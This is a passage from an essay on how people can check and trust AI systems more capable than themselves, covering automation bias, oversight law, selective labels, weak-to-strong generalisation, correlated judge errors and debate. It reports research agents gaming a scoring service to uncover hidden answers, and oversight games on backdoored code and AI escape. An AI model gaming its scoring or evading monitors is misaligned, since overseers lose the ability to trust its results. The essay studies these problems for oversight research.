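Explanations made no significant difference there either, but their form seems to matter. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 cases each, and any advice they saw from GPT-4 included its mistakes. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. Those who saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses gained little, although doctors are taught to think in such lists. When the first diagnosis was wrong, they still chose it in 63% to 80% of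 cases. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed a wrong diagnosis 30% of the time, about as often as those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

Part of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning may have come from better answers rather than better checking. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, while its first choice was right in only 65% when it produced a list. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after adjusting for this difference, but the advantage was not significant when GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format.

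In Pesapane's mammography experiment, making people answer before they saw the AI's advice changed little. A first answer may be more useful if a formula combines it with the AI's. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* summarises research that used more than 40,000 diagnoses of written cases. Combining human and AI diagnoses was more accurate than using either alone, because their errors differed. The doctor would then supply evidence and no longer have the final say. Her answers would improve the result only while she knew something the AI didn't, so combining answers wouldn't help a chess player.

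The remaining remedy is to plant known errors to give overseers something to find. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate because operators would stop trusting it. She cites a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made every decision themselves and also had to check the computer. Planted errors can also make people suspicious of correct outputs.

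Planted errors are more promising as a test of the overseer. If an AI errs once in 1,000 cases, a hospital would see only about ten real errors in 10,000 cases, and might not recognise them. Suppose the hospital plants 100 more and corrects them before they can affect a patient. If the radiologist catches 60, the hospital knows her detection rate for such errors to within about ten percentage points. It can also tell her which ones she missed, which is the feedback that Berger and colleagues found lacking in most experiments. But the result applies only to the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant.

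### Laws that require a human

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI, which includes many systems that screen job applicants, score borrowers or read medical scans. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. When a system identifies people remotely, for instance by their faces, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

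Article 14 does not apply yet. Lawmakers postponed it in July 2026 through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which refers to delays in preparing technical standards. For stand-alone high-risk systems, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary. For AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, including most medical devices, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

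Psychological research gives some reason to doubt these provisions. Parasuraman and Manzey found that instructions do not prevent automation bias, so making people aware of it may not help much. A second person adds little if both people tend to accept the same wrong match.

Ben Green makes a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). After examining 41 such policies, Green argues that people can't provide the oversight they require, and that the policies do harm by making flawed algorithms look acceptable without correcting them. An agency can answer critics by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, and keep using the algorithm. Green would require agencies to show in advance that an algorithm is appropriate and that the proposed oversight works, and to submit that justification for public review.

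Sánchez discusses a sepsis warning system that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone evaluated it independently. It missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Clinicians were free to ignore the alerts, but each saw one patient at a time and so could not tell how the system performed overall.

Green's objection is weaker against laws that require other safeguards besides human oversight. The AI Act also requires risk management and accuracy standards for high-risk systems, which could expose faults that an overseer would miss. Regulators may still struggle to tell whether the oversight is real. Sánchez observes that a clinician can satisfy an oversight rule by countersigning recommendations without examining them. A low override rate may mean that the overseer is inattentive or that the machine is very accurate, and testing whether the overseer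 catches planted errors would distinguish the two.

### Accountability and the power to stop

Defenders of these laws can reply that a human in charge is useful even if she rarely corrects an output, because someone has to answer for the decision and someone has to be able to stop the system.

Stopping a machine often takes less knowledge than correcting it. A clerk who sees a benefits program reject every applicant from one town can halt it without knowing who qualifies. In Bainbridge's analysis, a plant can shut down automatically at the first sign of trouble if doing so is simple and cheap. If the process can safely be left for several minutes, a person has time to find out what is wrong and shut it down by hand. But an aircraft can't be switched off in flight, and some failures unfold within seconds. In such cases, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response, and thought that nobody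 should build the process if no such response was possible and failure would be unacceptable.

Accountability gives an injured patient someone to hold responsible. Sánchez cites a report that the body handling negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. But blaming a doctor improves care only if she could have avoided the error. If she had no way to detect it, the people who could have prevented it are those who bought and tested the system and could have withdrawn it. They also see results from many patients, which she does not. A law that assigns responsibility only to the last person to approve a decision gives them less reason to look for errors.

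## How fast and how fully the truth comes back

A hospital that treats thousands of patients can notice a failing system only if it learns what happened to them. In the five fields, some outcomes are known within minutes and others are never known. Perhaps people were right to trust the specialists where outcomes came back quickly, cheaply and independently of the machine. Weather models and chess engines seem to support this. Mortgage ratings seem to support it too, since they lacked such feedback and people were wrong to trust them. But some cases don't fit, and they suggest a better version of the claim.

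### Kind and wicked environments

Psychologists have asked much the same question about human experts. Daniel Kahneman documented errors of judgement, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and other professionals whose quick decisions were often excellent. They set out to map their disagreements in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), but found that they mostly agreed. The paper concludes that an expert's intuition deserves trust if the situation contains valid cues (signs that reliably go with the outcome) and the expert has had enough practice to learn them. A burning house probably gives signs that it is about to collapse, and an experienced fire commander has seen them before. A stock trader has no such cues, because if public information predicted a share's future price, the current price would already reflect it.

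An expert's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would do. Results from the training school showed that the assessments were nearly worthless, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls an environment kind if it gives people accurate and reliable feedback, and wicked if feedback is missing or biased. Didau (2015), in *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?*, quotes Hogarth's example of a kind environment, in which a meteorologist soon learns whether her forecast was right. An emergency-room physician works in a wicked one. Kahneman and Klein repeat Hogarth's case of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between,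 and his predictions kept coming true because he was infecting people. He had plenty of feedback, but it was worthless because it depended on his own actions.

*The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments*, a 2015 paper that Hogarth co-wrote, defines the terms slightly differently. People learn in one setting and apply what they learned in another, and the environment is kind if the two settings match closely, regardless of how quickly feedback arrives.

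Machines can manage with weaker cues than human intuition needs, because they apply them consistently. Kahneman and Klein describe a study in which 29 clinicians judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. A formula fitted to each clinician's judgements was almost always more accurate than that clinician. But the person overseeing a machine still needs feedback to learn when it goes wrong.

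### The five fields compared

| Field | Delay | Cost of a check | What supplies the answer | Cases ever confirmed | Rare events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | Hours to days | Low, since people observe the weather anyway | The weather | Nearly all | A few major hurricanes a year |
| Chess and Go | Minutes | Almost nothing | The rules | Every game, but few single moves | Only those someone looks for |
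| Radiology | Days for a biopsy, years for a missed cancer | High | Pathology, follow-up or a panel | Most alarms, few all-clears | Few examples of each rare disease |
| DNA mixtures | None for mixtures made in a laboratory, usually endless in casework | Moderate for laboratory mixtures | The laboratory that made the mixture | Almost no casework | Only the kinds of sample that laboratories make |
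| Financial risk | A day for shares, years for bonds | Little beyond waiting | Markets and borrowers | Nearly all, eventually | Perhaps one crisis in a generation |

Trust was best founded in the top two fields, as the claim predicts, but the lower fields don't follow the predicted order. Trust in DNA software had a better basis than trust in mortgage ratings, even though courts may never learn the truth about a crime-scene stain, while every mortgage bond eventually pays or defaults. Laboratories can make as many DNA mixtures with known answers as they like to test the software, but nobody could create a housing slump to test a rating model.

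Five fields are too few to prove much, especially as they differ in other ways. For example, issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds, while the National Hurricane Center has no comparable financial conflict of interest.

### Cases that nobody confirms

The confirmed cases are also often unrepresentative, which their column doesn't show. *The Selective Labels Problem*, the 2017 paper that named this problem, gives the example of bail decisions, where the outcome is missing for every defendant kept in jail.

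D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls meeting the problem as a student, when he advised a company that made very small loans. The company wanted to know whether an AI would decide applications better than its loan officers had. Repayment records showed who was right when the officers had lent and the AI would have refused. But there were no records for the applications that the officers had refused and the AI would have approved, because those loans were never made.

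Suppose the officers approved 700 of 1,000 applicants. The AI would also have approved 700, of whom 600 are the same people and 100 are people the officers refused. If 30 of the 600 defaulted, the AI's default rate would have been between 30/700 and 130/700, or between 4% and 19%. A million more applications of the same kind would not narrow this range, because its width depends on how often the AI would lend to people the officers refused. D'Amour explains how to narrow it by randomly assigning applicants to two groups of officers who decide differently, since each group approves some people the other would refuse. A lender could also approve a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, and accept some losses to learn how many of them default.

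Retraining can make the problem worse. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that a model retrained only on the cases it accepted can end up as far from the correct model as the range of possible models allows. Their remedy is to assume the worst about rejected cases, within limits set by what is known about them. In a simulated lending market, this did nearly as well as a model given every outcome, but how well it works depends on how good those limits are.

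Radiology has the same gap, because doctors order biopsies mainly for patients whose scans look suspicious. Mortgage securities had a similar one. Issuers could redesign a structure that failed the rating model until it passed, so investors never saw how the rejected version would have performed. Weather forecasting avoids the problem because forecasters can observe a storm whether or not they predicted it.

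Predictions can also change the outcomes used to score them. Valdrighi and colleagues mention a model that predicts a high risk of disease and so prompts early treatment. If the treatment works, a correct warning looks like a false alarm. This is the reverse of the typhoid story, and it would make a good model seem inaccurate.

### What an error-free record shows

Even a representative record has limits, and a simple formula gives their size. If a system's true error rate is p, it gets through n independent trials without an error with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

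highest plausible error rate ≈ 3/n.

After 300 trials without an error, one can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1% (3/300). Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who were reporting no complications. It works for more than about 30 trials, and it gives an upper limit, so the true rate may be far lower.

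In Anderson's case, according to Forensic Magazine, the government's expert said that only one person in 146 trillion would match the gun's DNA as strongly. Confirming this by experiment would take about 440 trillion comparisons with no equally strong false match. Comparing one mixture with everyone alive would provide only eight billion comparisons, so the experiment would need some 55,000 mixtures.

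The largest relevant test in the case was far smaller. *TrueAllele Casework on Virginia DNA Mixture Evidence*, the 2014 study behind the program's 0.005% false-positive rate, compared 101 DNA profiles inferred from evidence with 30,000 computer-generated strangers, making about three million comparisons. The program wrongly favoured a match in 133 of them, with likelihood ratios of up to about 6,000. It made no errors above that ratio, but a test of this size can only show that the error rate there is below about one in a million. That limit is more than a hundred million times higher than the expert's figure, and the true limit is higher still, because comparisons that reuse the same 101 profiles are not fully independent.

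One in 146 trillion is therefore an output of the model and not an observed error rate, and different models give different figures. The court described the results of five other programs as similar to TrueAllele's. All five linked Anderson to the gun, but their ratios, as printed in Forensic Magazine, range from 1,710 to 17.2 trillion, a ten-billion-fold difference.

Observed errors in DNA testing are much more common. *Study of CTS DNA Proficiency Tests with Regard to DNA Mixture Interpretation* (Bille, Coble and colleagues, 2022) cites a draft federal review of tests on samples for which the organisers know the correct answers. The review counted 18 false positives in 110,408 possible responses, or about one in 6,100. This rate measures how often a laboratory's people and programs together report a false match, which matters more to a defendant than how often strangers match by chance.

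For rare events, the limits are too loose to help much. The Atlantic had three Category 5 hurricanes in 2025. The rule of three is inaccurate for so few trials, so we need the exact limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). A model that forecast all three storms well could still fail on as many as 63% of such storms. Getting the limit below 1% would take 300 storms, or a century of seasons like 2025. For financial crises, even a 10% limit would take about 30 crises. At one every 20 years, that is six centuries, and a bank's business would almost certainly change in that time.

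Forecasters who use physics-based models can also rely on the equations for moving air, which still hold in the strongest storms. No comparable laws describe how mortgage borrowers behave.

### Two kinds of exception

KataGo is the clearest counterexample to the original claim. Its users got fast, free and independent feedback from every game, yet for years they missed a flaw that an amateur could exploit. The two-settings definition explains why they missed it, since ordinary games were a wicked environment for learning how KataGo does against an opponent who wants it to fail, even though they were a kind one for learning how it does in ordinary games.

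Some experts earn trust even though feedback is slow. Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau, who found real expertise among livestock judges, astronomers and insurance analysts, and poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and court judges. Stockbrokers can check prices every day, while an astronomer may predict an eclipse that she won't live to see. People rightly believe the astronomer because the same theory has passed thousands of shorter tests and the planets will not change how they move.

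Life insurers have another way around the delay. An insurer that covers 100,000 people aged 40 may wait fifty years to settle any one policy. But if about 200 of them die each year, it will know within a year or two whether its mortality estimates are roughly right. Delay matters less when results arrive steadily, conditions change slowly, and the results are nearly independent of each other. Deaths usually meet this last condition, except in a pandemic, but mortgage defaults don't.

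A large margin of safety can also make up for missing feedback. S&P had no recent record to support its Great Depression test for AAA mortgage securities, yet very few of the tranches that passed it had defaulted by July 2009. Defaults were still about twelve times as common as S&P's software assumed, so the margin protected investors better than the estimate did.

So the original claim needs amending. Overseers need enough independent answers from cases like those the system will face. Speed helps because more answers arrive before conditions change, but it can't make up for answers about the wrong cases.

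### Sorting the work of a general AI

An expert can also deserve trust in one activity and not in another. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the norm. Auditors may judge unpaid invoices well and signs of fraud badly, and weather forecasters do better with temperature than with hail. A general AI would do far more kinds of work than an auditor, so it makes sense to judge its trustworthiness task by task instead of for the whole system.

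| Task | Delay | Cost of a check | What supplies the answer | Share confirmed | Rare events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code with tests | Seconds to hours | Computer time | Tests that someone wrote | Whatever the tests cover | Only those the tests anticipate |
| Formal proofs | Seconds to hours | Computer time | A proof checker | All | All that the theorem covers |
| Forecasts | Days to decades | Almost nothing | Events | All, if the question is precise | Very few |
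| Long research projects | Months to decades | Up to the cost of repeating the project | Later experiments | Few | Few |
| Policy advice | Years | High, where a trial is possible at all | Disputed comparisons | Only advice that someone follows | Almost none |
| Alignment research | Hours for many experiments, unknown for claims about future AI | Low to unlimited | Experiments or expert opinion | Mainly the experimental part | Some of the worst failures may have no precedent |

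Formal proofs provide the fastest and most complete check. A checker confirms each step mechanically, and a theorem about all numbers covers the rare ones too, so the rule of three doesn't apply. People still have to check that the theorem answers their question, as with the chess tables that left out the fifty-move rule. Tests for code are nearly as quick but cover only some of what a program might do. If the same AI writes the program and the tests, both may contain the same misunderstanding, so the tests are no longer an independent check.

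How soon a forecast can be checked depends on how far ahead it looks. An AI that predicts next month's inflation can build up a track record much as a weather model does. Long-range political forecasting may be hopeless, because the experts Philip Tetlock followed for some 15 years did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Scoring an AI on such questions would at least show whether it did any better.

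Policy advice has an extreme form of the selective labels problem because a government that follows one recommendation never sees what the alternatives would have done. If an AI warns of a bank run and the government guarantees deposits in time to prevent one, the warning will look mistaken.

### Research on alignment itself

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and some researchers hope to hand much of it to AI. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers how people would check such work and separates three kinds of research. People judge "number-go-up" research mainly by whether some precise measurement improved. They judge normal science, including mathematics, by whether a hypothesis fits the data or a derivation is correct. Conceptual research can't be settled by experiment or proof, so people have to judge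 it by thinking about it. Carlsmith's examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate, where he thinks humanity's record of reaching agreement is much weaker.

Carlsmith counts much of alignment research as normal science and is fairly optimistic about checking it. He proposes automating that part first, then using the automated research to develop better ways of checking the conceptual part.

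The division may be less clean than this plan needs. In the comments on the LessWrong forum's copy of *can we safely automate alignment research*, one reader argues that ordinary science also depends heavily on conceptual work. He had looked up how long the body takes to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters and found very different numbers. Before anyone can draw conclusions from such numbers, someone has to work out what each experiment measured.

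*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute, is more pessimistic. It argues that automated research could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment even if no AI is trying to sabotage it. If developers train research agents to produce work that reviewers approve, the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers are worst at catching. Copies of one model are also likely to make correlated errors, so agreement among a thousand of them may be little better evidence than the opinion of one.

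### Creating feedback where there was none

One could reply that people could shorten the delays in the table. DNA laboratories created feedback by making their own mixtures, and AI could speed up experiments or turn informal arguments into proofs that a machine can check.

The reply is strong for mathematics and much of software. If engineers can state exactly what a program must do, a machine-checked proof can cover inputs that no tester would think of. The reply also works for research whose subject can be simulated reliably or tested on a small scale. But a study of what a drug does over ten years still takes ten years, unless an earlier sign reliably predicts the result.

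Checking each step of a long project is another way to get answers sooner. Suppose a project has ten steps, and each has passed 300 tests without an error. The upper limit on the total error rate is then about 1%, because a higher total would probably have produced an error somewhere in the 3,000 tests. Adding up the steps' separate limits of 1% each would give 10%, but *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining limits in this way is too pessimistic. The 1% limit on the total covers only errors within steps. Bowkis and colleagues point out that people can also combine correct results into an overconfident conclusion, which tests of single steps would not reveal.

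A government can test a new benefit in randomly chosen towns, but it can't test a treaty that way because there is no comparison group. No one knows how to state the claim that a treaty will keep the peace as a theorem, either.

Alignment researchers can test their methods much as the DNA laboratories did, by building a model with a known flaw and seeing whether the methods find it. As with the mixtures, success shows that the methods work on the kinds of flaw that somebody thought to build. It is weaker evidence that they would find flaws that appear only in more capable systems. Faster experiments and proof checkers do not yet help much with conceptual claims, such as the claim that a certain kind of goal would be safe in a much more powerful AI.

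Developers may therefore train and test a general AI mainly on tasks with good feedback and then use it on tasks without good feedback. This would be a wicked environment under the two-settings definition. Carlsmith proposes studying how behaviour on easily checked tasks carries over to the rest, and he thinks such experiments could be very informative if the AI is not deliberately misleading the researchers. When checks are possible but take a lot of resources, researchers can check a random sample of tasks to see directly whether the behaviour carries over, but there may be no way to check some conceptual work.

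## Which ways of checking carry over to general AI

When nobody can score an AI's answers directly, overseers can use indirect checks, as people did with several of the specialists. DNA laboratories tested software on mixtures they had made, forecasters compared models with one another, and researchers trained an opponent to beat KataGo. AI researchers have tried similar checks on language models, often using a weak model in place of the human overseer and a strong one in place of the superhuman AI.

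### Test cases with known answers

Laboratory mixtures are useful tests of DNA software because they closely resemble casework samples. For general AI, most tasks with known answers are ones people can do, but the AI would be most valuable on tasks they can't.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, set up a small version of this problem at OpenAI. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, mistakes included, and trained a much larger model on those labels. The larger model might simply have copied the mistakes. But if it already knew how to do the task, flawed labels might be enough to show it which task its trainers wanted. They measured how much of the possible improvement the larger model achieved:

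gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the score the same large model gets after training on correct answers. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling.

With a supervisor at about the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks. It recovered nearly 80% when the training also rewarded it for confidence in its own answers, even where they contradicted the supervisor's labels. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing from the smallest supervisors and over 40% from supervisors close to their own size. Larger students recovered a smaller share from the same supervisor. Students usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task developers use to turn human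 feedback into training.

Burns and colleagues pointed out that their set-up might be too easy. GPT-4 was trained on human writing, which contains human-level solutions to such tasks but no superhuman ones. A future model will also be very good at predicting human behavior, so it may imitate its supervisors' errors more easily than GPT-4 did.

Later methods have come much closer to the ceiling. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) trained a small network to predict from the supervisor's internal activity whether each of its labels was correct, and kept only the labels rated most likely to be correct. The chess supervisor solved 6.9% of puzzles. A student trained on its filtered answers solved 44.1%, against 39.9% when trained on the official solutions. One reason the filtered answers worked better is that the chess engine Stockfish often rated the supervisor's supposedly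 wrong move above the official one. With a different family of models, the largest student reached only 41.5% with filtered answers, against 54.5% with official solutions.

The filter has to learn from some labelled examples. It worked on new question sets in the same format, but did worse when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the whole research problem to nine Claude agents at Anthropic. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap on a test of which chat answers people prefer. The agents recovered 97% within five days, for about $18,000. But when the researchers tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, the method produced no improvement beyond noise.

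The agents also cheated in ways nobody on the team had predicted. They could submit predictions to a scoring service as often as they liked, so they changed one label at a time and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the hidden answer. The 97% was measured on held-out test data, and the best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, so cheating is unlikely to explain all of it. Still, the agents improved their methods using a service that scored them against the right answers, and no such service would exist for superhuman tasks.

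Even within one subject, training helps less on tasks much harder than the ones a model was trained on. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, used the results of thousands of language models to sort test questions into ten levels of difficulty. They trained models on one level and tested them on the others. Training helped most at neighbouring levels and less at more distant ones, and it made some models worse. What was hard for the models also had little to do with school grade or other human measures of difficulty, so developers may not be able to tell how much harder a new task is for a model than the ones they tested.

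Developers may be able to spot poor generalisation from a model's training score. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained models on scarce data, noisy rewards or rewards that only stood in for correctness. Models whose training score rose slowly also improved on new problems, while those whose score quickly levelled off had mostly memorised. Developers can watch for this levelling off without knowing the answers to the hard tasks, but they can't use it to work out how accurate the model will be on those tasks.

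A safer approach is to obtain at least a few answers for the hard tasks themselves. The method of Yin and colleagues uses specialists who can only rule out a wrong option, so it requires less expertise but more answers. For a system that is right 85% of the time on four-option questions, about 335 of these partial answers estimate its accuracy as precisely as 100 full ones. The method also needs a fixed list of options, which a research project or a policy question rarely has.

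### Agreement between models

Developers often have one language model grade another's work, or have several vote. If the models agree, the developers accept the answer, much as the court in Anderson's case was reassured by five other DNA programs.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often this goes wrong. Suppose two judges wrongly accept shares p and q of the false claims they see, and their errors have correlation r. Then

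share of false claims both accept = p × q + r × √(p(1 − p)) × √(q(1 − q)).

When p and q are equal, this is the formula for the probability that two bonds both default. If one judge accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%, both would accept the same 0.5% of false claims if their errors were independent. With a correlation of 0.3 between their errors, that share would rise to about 2.5%.

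Language models' mistakes seem to become more correlated as the models improve. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) compared the mistakes of 130 language models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. They adjusted for accurate models agreeing more often because both are right, and compared each model only with models of similar accuracy from other developers. The more capable models made more similar mistakes.

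Goel and colleagues also found that AI judges give higher marks to models that make the same mistakes as they do. One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67% correct, but on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. The preference for similar models remained after the researchers adjusted for differences in accuracy.

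Newer models have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two answers was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they all made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

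n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

Adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help, since with r at 0.56 the result stays below 1.8 however large n becomes. Treating three such verdicts as three separate pieces of evidence repeats the radiologists' mistake of counting one shadow twice. The figure measures how much information the votes contain, and Hossain and colleagues warn that it does not predict the accuracy of a majority vote. In this test, the majority was right 93.3% of the time, slightly more than the average judge. On a second set of questions, which covered safety, the judges averaged 71% and their majority scored 68%.

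*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) uses the Gaussian copula from the finance section to describe the errors of language models, with a shared factor in place of the national economy.

Choosing judges from different companies may not make their errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same company share more errors, which suggests using judges from different companies. But Hossain and colleagues found that errors were about as correlated among leading models from different companies as among three Gemini models. Adding weaker open models made the panel's errors more independent but left the panel less accurate than the three leading models alone.

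Voting can also discard good answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so the weaker models outvoted the better ones.

Comparing two models' answers can reveal some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error. Up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false, and contradictions alone could establish that at least 11% were. However, two models that consistently accept only the false claim will pass this test, and training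 models to avoid contradictions will help them pass without necessarily making them more accurate.

Disagreement is still useful, because at least one of the models must be wrong. When the hurricane models disagreed about Isaias's path, forecasters knew the forecast was in doubt. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the models are right, and it gets weaker if their remaining errors become more alike.

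### Stated confidence

AlphaFold, DeepMind's program that predicts protein shapes, shows how useful a machine's confidence scores can be. It scores each residue (one link in the protein's chain) from 0 to 100, and biologists treat anything above 90 as very reliable. Terwilliger and colleagues (2023) compared its predictions with laboratory measurements and found substantial errors in about 10% of those with the highest confidence scores. The scores also don't account for other molecules that may attach to the protein and change its shape.

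With AlphaFold's confidence scores, a biologist can build on the high-scoring parts of a prediction, check the parts her experiment depends on, and ignore the rest. She can trust the scores because DeepMind trained AlphaFold to predict how closely each residue would match a measured structure, and laboratories keep producing new structures to test those predictions against.

Language models can also give probabilities, but less dependable ones. OpenAI reported in 2023 that the probabilities GPT-4 assigned to exam answers matched its accuracy closely before its final training and less closely afterwards. Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested a cruder measure by asking their small chess supervisor how sure it was of each move. At four of the five sizes they tried, students trained on its most confident moves did worse than students trained on moves chosen at random. The probability that the supervisor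 assigned to its own moves was a better guide. These were very small models, so the result is weak evidence of how well leading models judge themselves.

When some correct answers are available, an overseer can turn an unreliable score into a usable threshold. Uzunoğlu and colleagues used a small labelled sample to find a score above which fewer than 10% of the machine's labels should be wrong. The method worked, but only 16.1% of the labels passed. An overseer who insisted on that standard would have to discard most of the machine's output or check it another way.

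Training without reliable answers may not produce well-calibrated confidence. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves bounds on how well calibrated a strong model can be after training on a weak supervisor's labels and concludes that the supervisor needs to be accurate and well calibrated.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, avoid relying on the AI's confidence and adjust the overseers' caution instead. Several weak overseers score each action that the AI proposes, and the system penalises actions whose scores differ greatly from those of a safe default, such as doing nothing. The size of the penalty changes after every action:

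new caution = old caution + step × (harm − target)

Harm is scored as 1 if the action turned out badly and 0 if it didn't. With a target of 5%, one bad outcome raises caution as much as 19 good ones lower it, so over time the rate of bad outcomes settles at or below 5%. The proof holds even if an adversary chooses the situations. In tests on coding tasks and text games, the actual rates came close to the targets.

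But the formula responds only to harm that somebody observes. If the overseers notice only half of bad outcomes, they may see a rate of 5% while the true rate is about 10%. If a harm takes ten years to appear, caution will keep falling in the meantime.

### An opponent with a reason to find errors

KataGo's ordinary users had no reason to look for its flaws, but the adversary that beat it was trained to find them. Debate similarly rewards a language model for exposing another model's mistakes.

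*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tests a version of debate in which two models receive opposite answers to a question and argue over three rounds, replying to each other's points. A weaker model, the judge, then reads the transcript and picks a side. The hope is that a false answer is harder to defend than to attack, so the judge can tell which side is right even if it could not have answered the question itself.

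Early results were encouraging. Khan and colleagues (2024) had people judge answers to questions about stories they had not read, after debates in which the debaters could quote from the text. The judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. Recchia and colleagues describe another result from that experiment, in which a single model argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. A more capable model made the judges less accurate, because they agreed with it more often. However, Khan's judges lacked information more than ability, since an ordinary reader could understand the right quotation once a debater produced it.

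Engels and colleagues wanted to know what happens as the gap in ability grows. They measured ability on the Elo scale, on which a chess player rated 400 points below an opponent would expect to score about 9%. Besides debate, they tested three games in which one model tries to get past another. They also allowed for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. A chain fails if any link does, so two links that each hold 90% of the time hold together only 81% of the time. These are their estimates for a gap of 400 points, with the best number of links for each game:

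| Game | The overseer's task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot malicious code hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

A debate judge who flipped a coin would be right half the time, while random play almost never succeeds in the other games, so debate's much higher success rate is not directly comparable to theirs. Success generally falls as the gap widens, and in debate it approaches the 50% expected by chance.

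These percentages come from lines fitted to the results of many pairings, and the models were only playing roles. The fitted lines are encouraging for debate on one set of questions, where more capable debaters were no better at fooling judges and more capable judges were more often right. On another set, the judge's ability made little difference.

Another weakness of human judges is that they usually know the AI's answer. Recchia and colleagues told 192 people that a language model was right most of the time and asked them to judge its answers to difficult questions on law, medicine and an invented language. The participants moved towards the model's answer even when it was wrong, though only about half as far as when it was right. Some of them first read the model's best arguments for both possible answers, a very short form of debate. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong,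 but their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, and the difference could be due to chance. Both groups scored below the 75% they would have achieved by always accepting the model's answer.

In a second experiment, participants researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and believe evidence that supports what one already thinks. Hiding which side the AI favours might reduce this bias, but overseers who know that an AI is usually right may be able to guess which side it favours.

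Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment with more hopeful results, in which people working with a language model did better than either the model or people alone. Much of the gain could have come from people answering the questions whose answers they already knew and deferring to the model on the rest. This strategy works only while people know things that the AI doesn't.

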